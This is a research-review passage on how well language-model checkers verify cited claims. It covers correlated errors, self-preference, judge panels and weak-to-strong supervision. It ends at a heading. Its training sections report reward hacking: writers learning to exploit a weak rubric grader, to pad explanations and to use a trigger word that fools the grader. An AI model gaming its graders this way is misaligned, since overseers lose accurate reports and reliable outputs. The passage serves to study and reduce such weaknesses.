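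Researchers call errors correlated when the writer and checker make the same mistakes more often than expected by chance. A developer who tests the checker only on claims from other writers can easily miss correlated errors, because a checker with a 10% false pass rate on those claims could still have a 40% rate on this writer's.

### Measuring the overlap

Error consistency is one measure of correlated errors. It compares c_obs, the share of items on which two judges are both right or both wrong, with c_exp, the share expected if the judges were independent. For judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂, c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and error consistency is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

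We can treat the writer and checker as the two judges in the example above, counting each unsupported claim as a mistake by the writer. Each is right 90% of the time, so c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the checker misses 10 unsupported claims, both are right on 810 of the 1,000 claims and both are wrong on 10, so c_obs is 0.82 and error consistency is 0. If it misses 40, c_obs is 0.88 and error consistency is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33.

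Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted this measure to multiple-choice questions. Error consistency counts two models as matching even when they pick different wrong answers. It also treats a model that is 51% sure of an answer like one that is 99% sure. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, and c_obs is now the average of this over all questions. The agreement expected by chance is

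c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × m

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). CAPA is then (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), as before.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and each gives the correct option an average probability of 0.6. Then c_exp is 0.36 + 0.16 / 3, or about 0.41. If their observed agreement is 0.60, CAPA is 0.19 / 0.59, or about 0.32. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA equals error consistency.

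*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. This measure doesn't work for support checks, because two wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same claim are always identical. But it does show whether models from different companies make the same factual errors, which would affect both writers and checkers.

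### Developers, architectures and capability

Kim and colleagues used answers to exam-style questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option. On Stanford's Helm, which covered 71 models, the average pair did so 60% of the time. Each question there has three wrong options, so models guessing among them would agree a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the average across 349 models was 42.3%. Most of its questions have ten options, and agreement by chance would be 12.7%.

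Sharing a developer or an architecture raised the agreement only moderately. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones, compared with about 5 points more often on the Hugging Face data.

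Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that using a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models differ.

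Part of the overlap may come from the tests. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, and if the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the models' remaining apparent errors. Neither problem seems likely to explain an overlap three times the chance level, but it is less certain that the overlap rises with capability than that it exists.

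### Where shared errors come from

Models could make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same public text, and often on one another's outputs. One recent checker, Perplexity's Decider, started from an Alibaba model, and its training code uses labels from an OpenAI model. In *AttributionBench*, GPT-3.5 accepted a source about a man who fell out of favour as evidence that he "became a traitor". A writer that had learned to treat falling out of favour and becoming a traitor as equivalent would produce the claim, and a checker that had learned the same thing would pass it. Switching to another developer's checker only helps if that developer's training differs on this point.

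A checker may also favour text like its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues defined self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of people and other models. They distinguished this from self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own outputs, because a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

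Some self-preference is justified, since a capable model's answers may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated justified cases from harmful ones, in which the model preferred its own answer even though it was objectively worse. Much of the preference in capable models was justified, but some harmful self-preference remained, especially on questions the model itself answered badly. Stronger models erred less often, but showed more harmful self-preference when they did. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced harmful self-preference.

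Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour other models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, as measured by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, but the partial correlations controlling for accuracy were still 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Excluding the writer's own model from the judging therefore doesn't remove the bias.

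A support checker may also fill gaps in the source from memory. Suppose a writer says that George Harrison's *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968 and cites a page that gives only Harrison's date of birth. A checker that has the same release date in memory might pass the claim. The writer also relied on memory instead of the page, so both are likely to make this error. If the remembered date is wrong, the checker passes a false claim with no evidence behind it.

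*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gives good evidence that a judge's memory can override a text it is given. The researchers replaced the correct answer in the judges' answer key with a different one, and the judges often kept grading by what they already believed. When the replacement matched a judge's belief, grading was nearly as accurate as with the original key, so the judges could follow a key that didn't contradict their beliefs.

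Developers can tell a checker not to use outside knowledge. The checker in *Verifiable by Construction* is told to treat the quotation as the only source of support and to use the user's question only to understand what the claim is about. When two verdicts seem equally justified, it must choose the less generous one. Such instructions probably help, but the judges who ignored a swapped answer key also had a text to grade against. A stronger test would be to change a fact in the source and see whether the checker still passes the claim.

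### When the same model writes and checks

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttrScore, the small checker that Goo and colleagues later compared with GPT-4o. In an early test, the team collected 242 cited statements from Microsoft's New Bing search engine and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 matched their labels about 85% of the time, but New Bing also ran on GPT-4, and the team warned that this might have biased the result.

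The test can't show whether GPT-4 shared the writer's blind spots, because there was no second writer to compare. GPT-4 scored only 56% to 60% on artificial examples that the team built from question-answering datasets. That seems to be evidence against a shared blind spot, but those examples were a different task with noisier labels. The team found that about 31% of GPT-4's mistakes involved missed details such as numbers and dates. Another 14% involved comparing quantities, as when GPT-4 accepted an average salary of $131,930 although the source gave $132,147. In about a third of the mistakes, GPT-4 overlooked the context or didn't base its verdict on the source, perhaps relying on memory.

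Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *Verification Mirage* to separate the two explanations. Six models answered medical questions about scans and other images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written them. The analysis accounted for differences in how readily models accepted answers and in how hard their errors were to spot.

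All six judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher than for other models' wrong answers. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

Hiding the original wrong answer from a model didn't solve the problem. When the model answered the question again, it made the same or a compatible mistake in 79.0% of cases. About 66% of the wrong acceptances remained after the image was swapped for a similar one, so the verdict often didn't depend on the image it was supposed to be based on.

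The errors also persisted when the model used its own verdicts as feedback. Over five rounds of answering, checking and revising, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

These were small open-weight models, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they accepted more wrong answers on medical questions than on general ones. Current large models reading text would probably do better. Still, the comparison between a model's own errors and other models' errors is the clearest direct evidence that models are poor checkers of their own writing.

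Tests for self-preference need careful controls because some models' mistakes are harder to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own answers. GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's answers and caught more in its own, so Gemini's result may reflect harder-to-find errors rather than self-preference.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to general knowledge. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the answers the checker accepted minus the accuracy of all the solver's answers. If 70% of a solver's answers are correct and 80% of its accepted answers are correct, the gain is 10 percentage points.

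Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family (Llama and Qwen are separate families). The gains shrank as solver and checker became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, though slightly less likely to accept them from others. The researchers suspect that a second pass adds little because reasoning models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did this checking in 96% of their outputs.

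### What the source adds

The checker in these problem-solving tests had the same information as the solver, plus the proposed answer, and often could check that answer only by solving the problem again. A support checker has an easier job because it compares one claim with one text.

*VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can usefully check its own work. The checker can focus on one claim, whereas the writer uses the same tools to produce a whole answer. A targeted look at the source may turn up evidence that the writer left out. If several attempts at the same task give different values, the checker also has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

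Evidence from research agents gives this argument some support. Most of the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced in Nvidia's research system were in citations. A model can lose track of which page a fact came from without misunderstanding the page. The same model, given the claim and the page in a new session, has a good chance of noticing the mistake. It is much less likely to notice if the writer misunderstood the page, because the checker would repeat the step that went wrong.

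*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares review with and without a second model. The strongest second model found 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% without one. Second models ranged from 35% to 58%, so a less capable one could do worse than none. On computer code, the strongest second model found slightly more errors, but only 36% of its objections were right, compared with 47% without a second model.

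Jin and colleagues found a way to make the same model check more independently. They turned the disputed answer into a small factual question about the image, had the model answer it in a session that contained neither the original answer nor the alternative, and then compared the result with both. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer.

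A support checker could do something similar. One session would read the cited page and report the album's release date without seeing the claim, and a program or a second session would compare that date with the one in the claim. This suits numbers, names and dates. It would be harder for a claim that a singer had grown more discerning in her choices, because the question given to the first session would reveal much of the claim.

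### A different kind of judge

If language models make the same mistakes because they resemble one another, a checker with a different design might make different ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. They compared both with three language models on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks with human labels, such as grades for essays and chatbot replies.

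The decision models were much cheaper than the language models and often about as accurate, but the two tended to be wrong on the same items. When Jev gave a wrong grade, the language models gave the same wrong grade more often than expected by chance. The researchers estimated chance from how often each language model gave that wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human label. The excess was 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets of graded items and 9 points on the seventh. The excess was largest where Jev was most confident. The Decider showed the same pattern on six of the seven sets.

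Some of these shared errors may be disagreements about standards. The judges read criteria that the researchers wrote, while the human raters followed each benchmark's instructions. On six of the sets, Jev and all the language models graded more harshly than people did, which could happen if the raters were following a convention that the judges never saw. Rao and Callison-Burch list this among several possible causes and say that their data can't separate them. Whatever the cause, adding Jev to a language model would do little to help a developer match people's verdicts.

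### Is a 16% overlap low?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. The researchers collected 2,458 cases in which people had decided whether a long AI output, either a research report or a record of a coding session, met one specific requirement. Among three of the best judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7), the average overlap between the sets of errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. The researchers call this surprisingly low and conclude that strong judges aren't interchangeable.

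But accurate judges should share few errors if their errors are independent. These three were wrong about 7.5% of the time on research reports and about 13% of the time on coding. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of the errors either of them makes, two independent judges with those error rates would overlap by only about 4% on research reports and 7% on coding. The observed overlaps are three to four times the chance level, which corresponds to a correlation between the judges' errors of a little over 0.2.

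Judges also share fewer errors when they differ in strictness. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini often accepted partial evidence, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about details. A lenient judge mostly errs on requirements that the output failed, and a strict one on requirements that it met, so their errors rarely coincide. Pairing them would catch some of the lenient judge's false passes, but a single judge with a stricter instruction might catch many of the same ones.

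The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. In every study here that compared language models with one another, the models shared more errors than chance would produce, but strong models on well-defined tasks still differed on most individual errors. Peng and colleagues compared judges with other judges, so their figures don't show how often a judge overlooks a writer's mistake because it would have made the same one.

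### What a panel buys

Developers often have several models vote, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. Their task was entailment, or deciding whether one text implies another, which is close to support checking. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people.

Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

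effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Two other datasets gave similar results, including one with a different task, picking the more plausible of two explanations.

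| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single model | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (mixed sources) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI (image captions) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

Kohli's simulation, which allowed for some items being harder than others, estimated that the panel of nine judges would have scored about 94% on MNLI if their errors had been independent. The actual score was 72%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of those items. The formula for effective votes gave higher values for the human annotators than for the judges, between 4.0 and 5.8.

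A panel can still help a developer who doesn't know which model is best. On MNLI, the panel's vote scored 4.5 points above the nine models' average of 67.5%, the expected score of a model chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI but only slightly better than average on MNLI, where Qwen3-32B was best. Finding the best model for a task takes human labels for that task. A developer who has those labels can usually use one model and avoid paying for the other eight.

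*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less correlation among ten open-weight judges, which together were worth 3.51 independent judges. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family had more errors in common, but the panel was still worth only 3.36 independent judges. The paper also warns against treating every vote as a separate observation. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, a statistical test that counts all 1,000 votes as independent will make a small difference look much more certain than it is.

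Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was reliably more accurate than the best single judge, even with a decision model among the voters. Goo and colleagues add that a vote has no fixed standard. Their checkers differed widely in strictness, so a majority verdict would depend on which models the developer chose. Having one model judge several times and taking a vote helps only with random variation. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, because further votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

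Instead of taking a majority vote, a developer screening answers could reject any claim that either of two checkers rejects. Suppose each checker passes 20 of 100 unsupported claims. If their errors were independent, both would pass only 4. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, both would pass about 7, and at 0.39 about 10. If each also rejects 10 of 100 supported claims, with the same 0.39 correlation, the pair would reject about 15. The second checker would then halve the number of unsupported claims that get through but increase the number of supported claims rejected by half. That may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for a training reward.

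### Testing a particular pair

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors against correct labels separately for each model it judges. For citations, a developer could follow the design that Jin and colleagues used on medical images. The developer would collect claims from several writers, have people label them, and run every checker on every writer's unsupported claims without revealing who wrote them. If a checker passes many more of its own model's unsupported claims than the other checkers do, but passes other writers' unsupported claims at about the same rate as they do, it shares that model's blind spots.

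If about half of all citations fail, collecting 100 unsupported claims from each of six writers would mean reading around 1,200 claims. One person could do this in about 48 hours at the pace of the raters in the DeepMind experiment, which is practical. A hundred unsupported claims per writer is enough to tell a false pass rate of 40% from one of 10%, but not 15% from 10%.

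## Can a weaker checker supervise a stronger writer?

Choosing a checker from another developer may reduce shared mistakes, but it leaves open how capable the checker has to be. Developers often pick one that is weaker than the writer, because a checker has to read every claim in every answer and a small model costs less to run. When the writer is the most capable model available, any other model used as the checker will be weaker.

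Little of the evidence is about citations. The exceptions are GopherCite, two recent training methods and the benchmark by Leung and colleagues. The experiments that followed a model while it trained against an imperfect grader used medical and science questions, computer code or access rules, so they apply to citations only by analogy.

### Comparing is easier than writing

To produce a cited claim, a writer has to decide what to search for, open pages, pick out a relevant fact and keep track of where it came from. The checker starts with the claim and the page. To reject the false claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, it only has to find the word "infinite" in the textbook's definition. A model could do this reliably without being able to write the report.

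The benchmark results fit this view, since expensive checkers judged factual support no more accurately than cheap ones. The same was true when the eight models judged whether a page was relevant to a claim. GPT-5-mini had the highest F1, at 0.908, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 14 times as much and scored 0.700. But Leung and colleagues planted most of the errors, so the results don't show that a cheap checker can find the mistakes a much stronger writer makes on its own.

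GopherCite comes closer to a direct test. Its writer had 280 billion parameters, 40 times as many as its reward model, and human raters still found most of its answers plausible and supported. The answers were short and each came with an exact quotation, so they were much easier to judge than a long research report.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Research on whether a strong model can learn from a weak one gives another reason for optimism. Burns and colleagues introduced the standard experiment, called weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. A small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. One copy of a larger model trains only on those labels. A second copy trains on correct labels to show what the first copy could have achieved.

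Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − small model) / (copy trained on correct labels − small model)

If the small model is right on 70% of examples, the copy on 90% and the student on 84%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap (14 of 20 points). In the experiments, students often outperformed the models that had labelled their training data.

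Weak labels may bring out knowledge the strong model already has instead of teaching it something new, an explanation that *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops mathematically. This would suit citations, because a capable writer can probably already tell whether a page supports a claim, and the labels would only need to get it to use that ability.

Later work found that the gains can shrink or disappear on new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student models to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.52 on another. A second did slightly worse than its supervisor on new data. To address this, the team penalised students for drifting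 from their original internal representations. The penalty raised the gain in one transfer from 0.60 to 4.41 points, but left another student 2.61 points behind its supervisor.

These were preferences about chatbot answers, but the same could happen with support labels. A writer trained on a weak checker's verdicts about encyclopaedia pages might not apply what it learned to court judgments. The study also provides little evidence about large gaps in capability. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between the small model and the large one trained on correct labels, which is only possible if the small model was already almost as good.

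Leung and colleagues stretch the 2023 result when they cite it as a sign that an imperfect judge need not spoil training. In that experiment, by Burns and colleagues, the small model labels a fixed set of examples that the student cannot influence. In reinforcement learning, the writer produces the text that the checker judges, so it can drift towards whatever the checker gets wrong.

### Better writers make mistakes that are harder to find

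Even on a fixed set of answers, a checker may do worse as writers improve. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-4.1-mini each turned the same 800 questions into database queries, and GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each query was to be correct. It scored a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one 72.4% of the time among its own queries and 67.7% of the time among GPT-4.1-mini's.

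Richardson attributes the drop to the stronger model making subtler errors. Shared blind spots can't explain it, because GPT-4o-mini did better on its own queries. A method that used no judge, and only measured how often a writer repeated the same query, also got worse, from 67.5% to 64.1%. So the remaining errors may have been harder for any method to detect. Two writers are too few to establish a trend.

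*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect graders, mostly in mathematics and code, reports a larger drop. In one of those studies, a grader without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A support checker can compare claims with the source, so its catch rate should drop less.

Longer sources should also make checking harder. To verify a claim that a report never mentions side effects, a checker must read the whole report. A checker that receives only an extract, or skims a long page, may pass the claim when it is false. The Leung benchmark doesn't vary source length, so it can't measure how quickly accuracy falls as sources get longer.

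A stronger writer could also quote selectively. Suppose a trial report says that a drug reduced pain in the first month but the benefit had disappeared by the third. A writer might claim that the drug reduces pain and quote only the first half of that sentence. A checker that sees only the quoted words should accept the claim. One that reads the whole page could object, provided its instructions count missing context as a fault.

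Some training methods make this hard for the checker to catch. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training research agents with a model that judges each cited statement against the cited snippet. The model's instructions allow it to rate a statement fully supported when "most information" in the statement comes from the snippet, whereas TREC's assessors required all of it. A statement can be rated partially supported even if a small part of it contradicts the snippet. These verdicts feed into 60% of the citation reward, and citation formatting determines the other 40%. An agent could do well under these rules while adding a small unsupported detail to many of its sentences.

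### Twenty attempts at one claim

A checker with a false pass rate of 5% will accept about five of every 100 unsupported claims if it sees each one once.

A checker that wrongly passes 5% of unsupported claims is much less effective if the writer can try again. Suppose the writer makes 20 independent attempts at a claim that no source supports, and the system keeps any attempt that passes. The chance that the checker rejects all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one gets through about 64% of the time. Even with a false pass rate of 1%, at least one gets through about 18% of the time.

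Real attempts are not independent. If the writer only rewords the same claim, the checker will probably give similar verdicts, so the chance of a false pass in 20 attempts will be lower than 64%. But if certain phrasings tend to fool the checker and the writer tries them, the chance could be much higher.

Selection does the most harm when support is hard to find. Suppose a checker passes 80% of supported claims and 5% of unsupported ones. If half of the claims a writer tries are supported, about 6% of the accepted claims are unsupported. If only one in ten is supported, 36% of the accepted claims are unsupported. Trying more claims doesn't lower either percentage, because the accepted claims contain the same mix of supported and unsupported ones.

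In the second case, the checker would have to pass supported claims about 890 times as often as unsupported ones to keep unsupported claims to 1% of those it accepts. If it passed 80% of supported claims, its false pass rate could be no higher than 0.09%. A developer would need to see it reject more than 3,000 unsupported claims in a row to be reasonably sure of that. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar theoretical result, in which a grader's behaviour near a false pass rate of zero limits how accurate selection can be.

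Training adds a further step, because an attempt that passes also makes similar attempts more likely. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and the reward for each depends on how it compares with the rest:

push = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If the checker accepts one of eight answers, that answer gets a push of about +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. If it accepts four, each of those four gets only +1. False passes therefore have the most influence on questions where the writer rarely succeeds, and they also make up the largest share of passes on those questions.

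### A weak grader in medicine and science

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed this process through training. Each medical or science question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A grader marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. The writer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model.

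The team trained the writer separately with two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS 120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers, but their scores did not affect training. If the grader's score rose and the panel's didn't, the writer was probably learning to raise the grader's score without writing better answers.

Every 25 training steps, the team also collected the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

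| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS 120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% medicine, 76% science | 92% in both |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | 10% medicine, 20% science | 5% medicine, 6% science |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
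| HealthBench score of the medical model | peaked at 0.293, then fell | still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS 120B, the two scores stayed close together. HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors, confirmed the difference. Under the weak grader, the medical model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer watching only the training reward would not have seen this decline.

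Part of the rise in rejected credits could have happened without any exploitation. A writer learns to meet the easy criteria first, so later credits are more likely to be mistakes. But the same should have happened with GPT-OSS 120B, where the share of rejected credits didn't rise.

The weak grader here was probably more capable than the writer it supervised. The team repeated the medical run with writers of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. A grader's error rate on the task seems to matter more than whether it is more capable than the writer overall.

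The team classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 33%, the largest group, the criterion asked for two things and the grader credited an answer that met only one. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o made both mistakes when checking citations at TREC, where it overlooked the end of a sentence or gave partial credit for a shared theme. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS 120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

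Training with a more accurate grader still left problems. Panel models that had the rubric preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS 120B as its grader over the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less often correct. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little of it penalised errors.

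Citation rewards have a similar gap. A writer can get perfect support verdicts by copying sentences from its sources or by making only obvious claims. Rewards that also score the answer's usefulness can counter this.

The study has limits besides its subject. The models on the panel might make the same mistakes as the graders, although the panel models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The team also ran each configuration only once.

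### When a noisy grader is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models to write short computer programs, using tests of whether each program worked, and deliberately corrupted the test results.

In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every result for a whole group of answers to the same problem. Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.890 after clean training. Its final score was within 1 point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and about 2 points lower with 30%. At 40% or more, its score dropped substantially. The validation set had only 90 problems, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

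Training tolerated this noise because the researchers decided separately each time whether to reverse a group. Reversing a whole group makes good answers look bad and bad ones look good, so that training step pushes the model in the opposite direction from the correct one. If p is the chance of a reversal, the average push is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. With p at 20%, the model still moves in the right direction on average, at 60% of the strength.

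Errors affecting individual answers reduced the best score more. Reversing 10% of individual answers lowered it from 0.900 to 0.864, and reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. These errors change which answer in a group looks best, and GRPO uses that comparison.

None of this noise depended on the program's content, so the model couldn't exploit it. Plesner and colleagues note that these experiments don't model a grader with lasting blind spots.

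They also replaced the tests with language models that judged each program by reading it and predicting whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the writer's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, half the size of the writer, the writer's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

Even so, the writer had started at 0.487, so a weaker judge did improve a stronger writer. Some of that gain may have come from the writer learning to finish its answers in the required format. Each judge had one training run, and predicting whether code will run correctly is probably harder than comparing a claim with a page.

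### Errors a writer can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these findings by separating the rate of errors from their structure. If a grader's errors are random, the strength of the training signal depends on a single number:

J = 1 − false pass rate − false reject rate

J is also the divisor in the earlier formula for correcting a system's measured pass rate. When J is 1, the grader is perfect. When it is 0, the rewards carry no information, and when it is negative, they reinforce the wrong behavior. When J is positive, random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final score if training time is limited.

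On Leung and colleagues' citations, J is about 0.68 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.51 for GPT-OSS 120B. If the checkers' errors were random, GPT-5.4-mini would give the stronger signal, even though it accepted about six times as many unsupported claims.

But a checker's errors are unlikely to be random. The survey describes an arithmetic experiment with a grader designed to accept any wrong answer that contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model learned to use it, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

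The damage was greater when the trigger helped more and when the model used it more often before training. This is a concern for citations because research agents already tend to cite pages that are on the right topic but don't contain the facts they are cited for. A checker that gives credit for a shared topic would reward those citations.

Two checkers with the same error rates could therefore have very different effects on training. One might reject a random tenth of good citations and accept a random tenth of bad ones. The other might accept nearly every claim that cites a page on the right topic and makes one correct statement before an invented one. Both could get the same score on a benchmark made up of claims with changed dates or reversed meanings.

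A grader's accuracy is still a rough guide to how well it will train a model. In one surveyed study, graders with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than it started, and graders with 92% or more improved it. Mahmoud and colleagues also got better results from the more accurate of their two graders. But Gupta and Joshi warn that accuracy before training predicts results only roughly, since a grader may do worse as the writer's answers change.

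### Too generous or too strict

Developers who can't remove a checker's errors can still choose which way it errs. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions by having models explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. The models named which of ten features, such as the user's role, had decided the outcome. Because the system's rules were known, a program could work out the correct answer exactly. Of the training experiments, this is the closest to citation checking, because the reward depends on the reasons a model gives.

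The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters against the exact reward and against several flawed versions of it. One flawed grader checked only whether the named features were enough to explain the decision. Naming extra features never lowered its score, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three had decided the outcome. The grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to about 0.87.

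Grading errors did little harm when they mostly preserved the ranking of answers. A language model used as a grader scored explanations slightly too low but usually ranked them correctly, and the model trained with it ended at 0.865, matching the result from the exact reward.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same rate of such errors, graders that scored explanations too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored them too strictly. When the team repeated the work with different software and another model, the direction of the effect stayed the same but its size changed. The loss from the padding grader was about 0.22 points in the original set-up and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the repeats, and the team couldn't identify why.

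A citation writer could pad in the same way. If a checker accepts a claim whenever at least one of its citations supports it, adding weak citations carries no penalty and might get the claim accepted. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, penalizes this kind of inflation by lowering the reward when the ratio of citations to sources exceeds 3.5. That would discourage citing the same few papers repeatedly, but probably not adding new, irrelevant ones. A more direct remedy is to judge each citation separately and lower the reward for each one that doesn't help.

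Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to prefer a strict grader if they must choose between strict and lenient. But Leung and colleagues suggest reducing excessive strictness first, because they found that checkers rejected many good citations and warn that this could teach a writer to hedge or cite less.

Suppose a writer's claims had the same mix as their benchmark, and it made eight attempts at each claim with independent verdicts. Based on the benchmark's counts, GPT-OSS 120B, the stricter checker, would reject all eight about 37% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every reward is the same. GPT-5.4-mini would reject all eight only about 9% of the time, but 43% of the attempts it rewarded would lack support, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS 120B.

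Wasted groups use up computing time, but a developer can make up for some of them with more attempts or easier questions. Rewarding unsupported claims trains the writer to make more of them. The strict checker therefore looks safer for training, as long as it accepts enough good citations for the writer to learn from. If it always rejects a particular kind of good citation, such as those for claims that need a small calculation, the writer could learn to avoid making such claims.

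### Checking the checker during training

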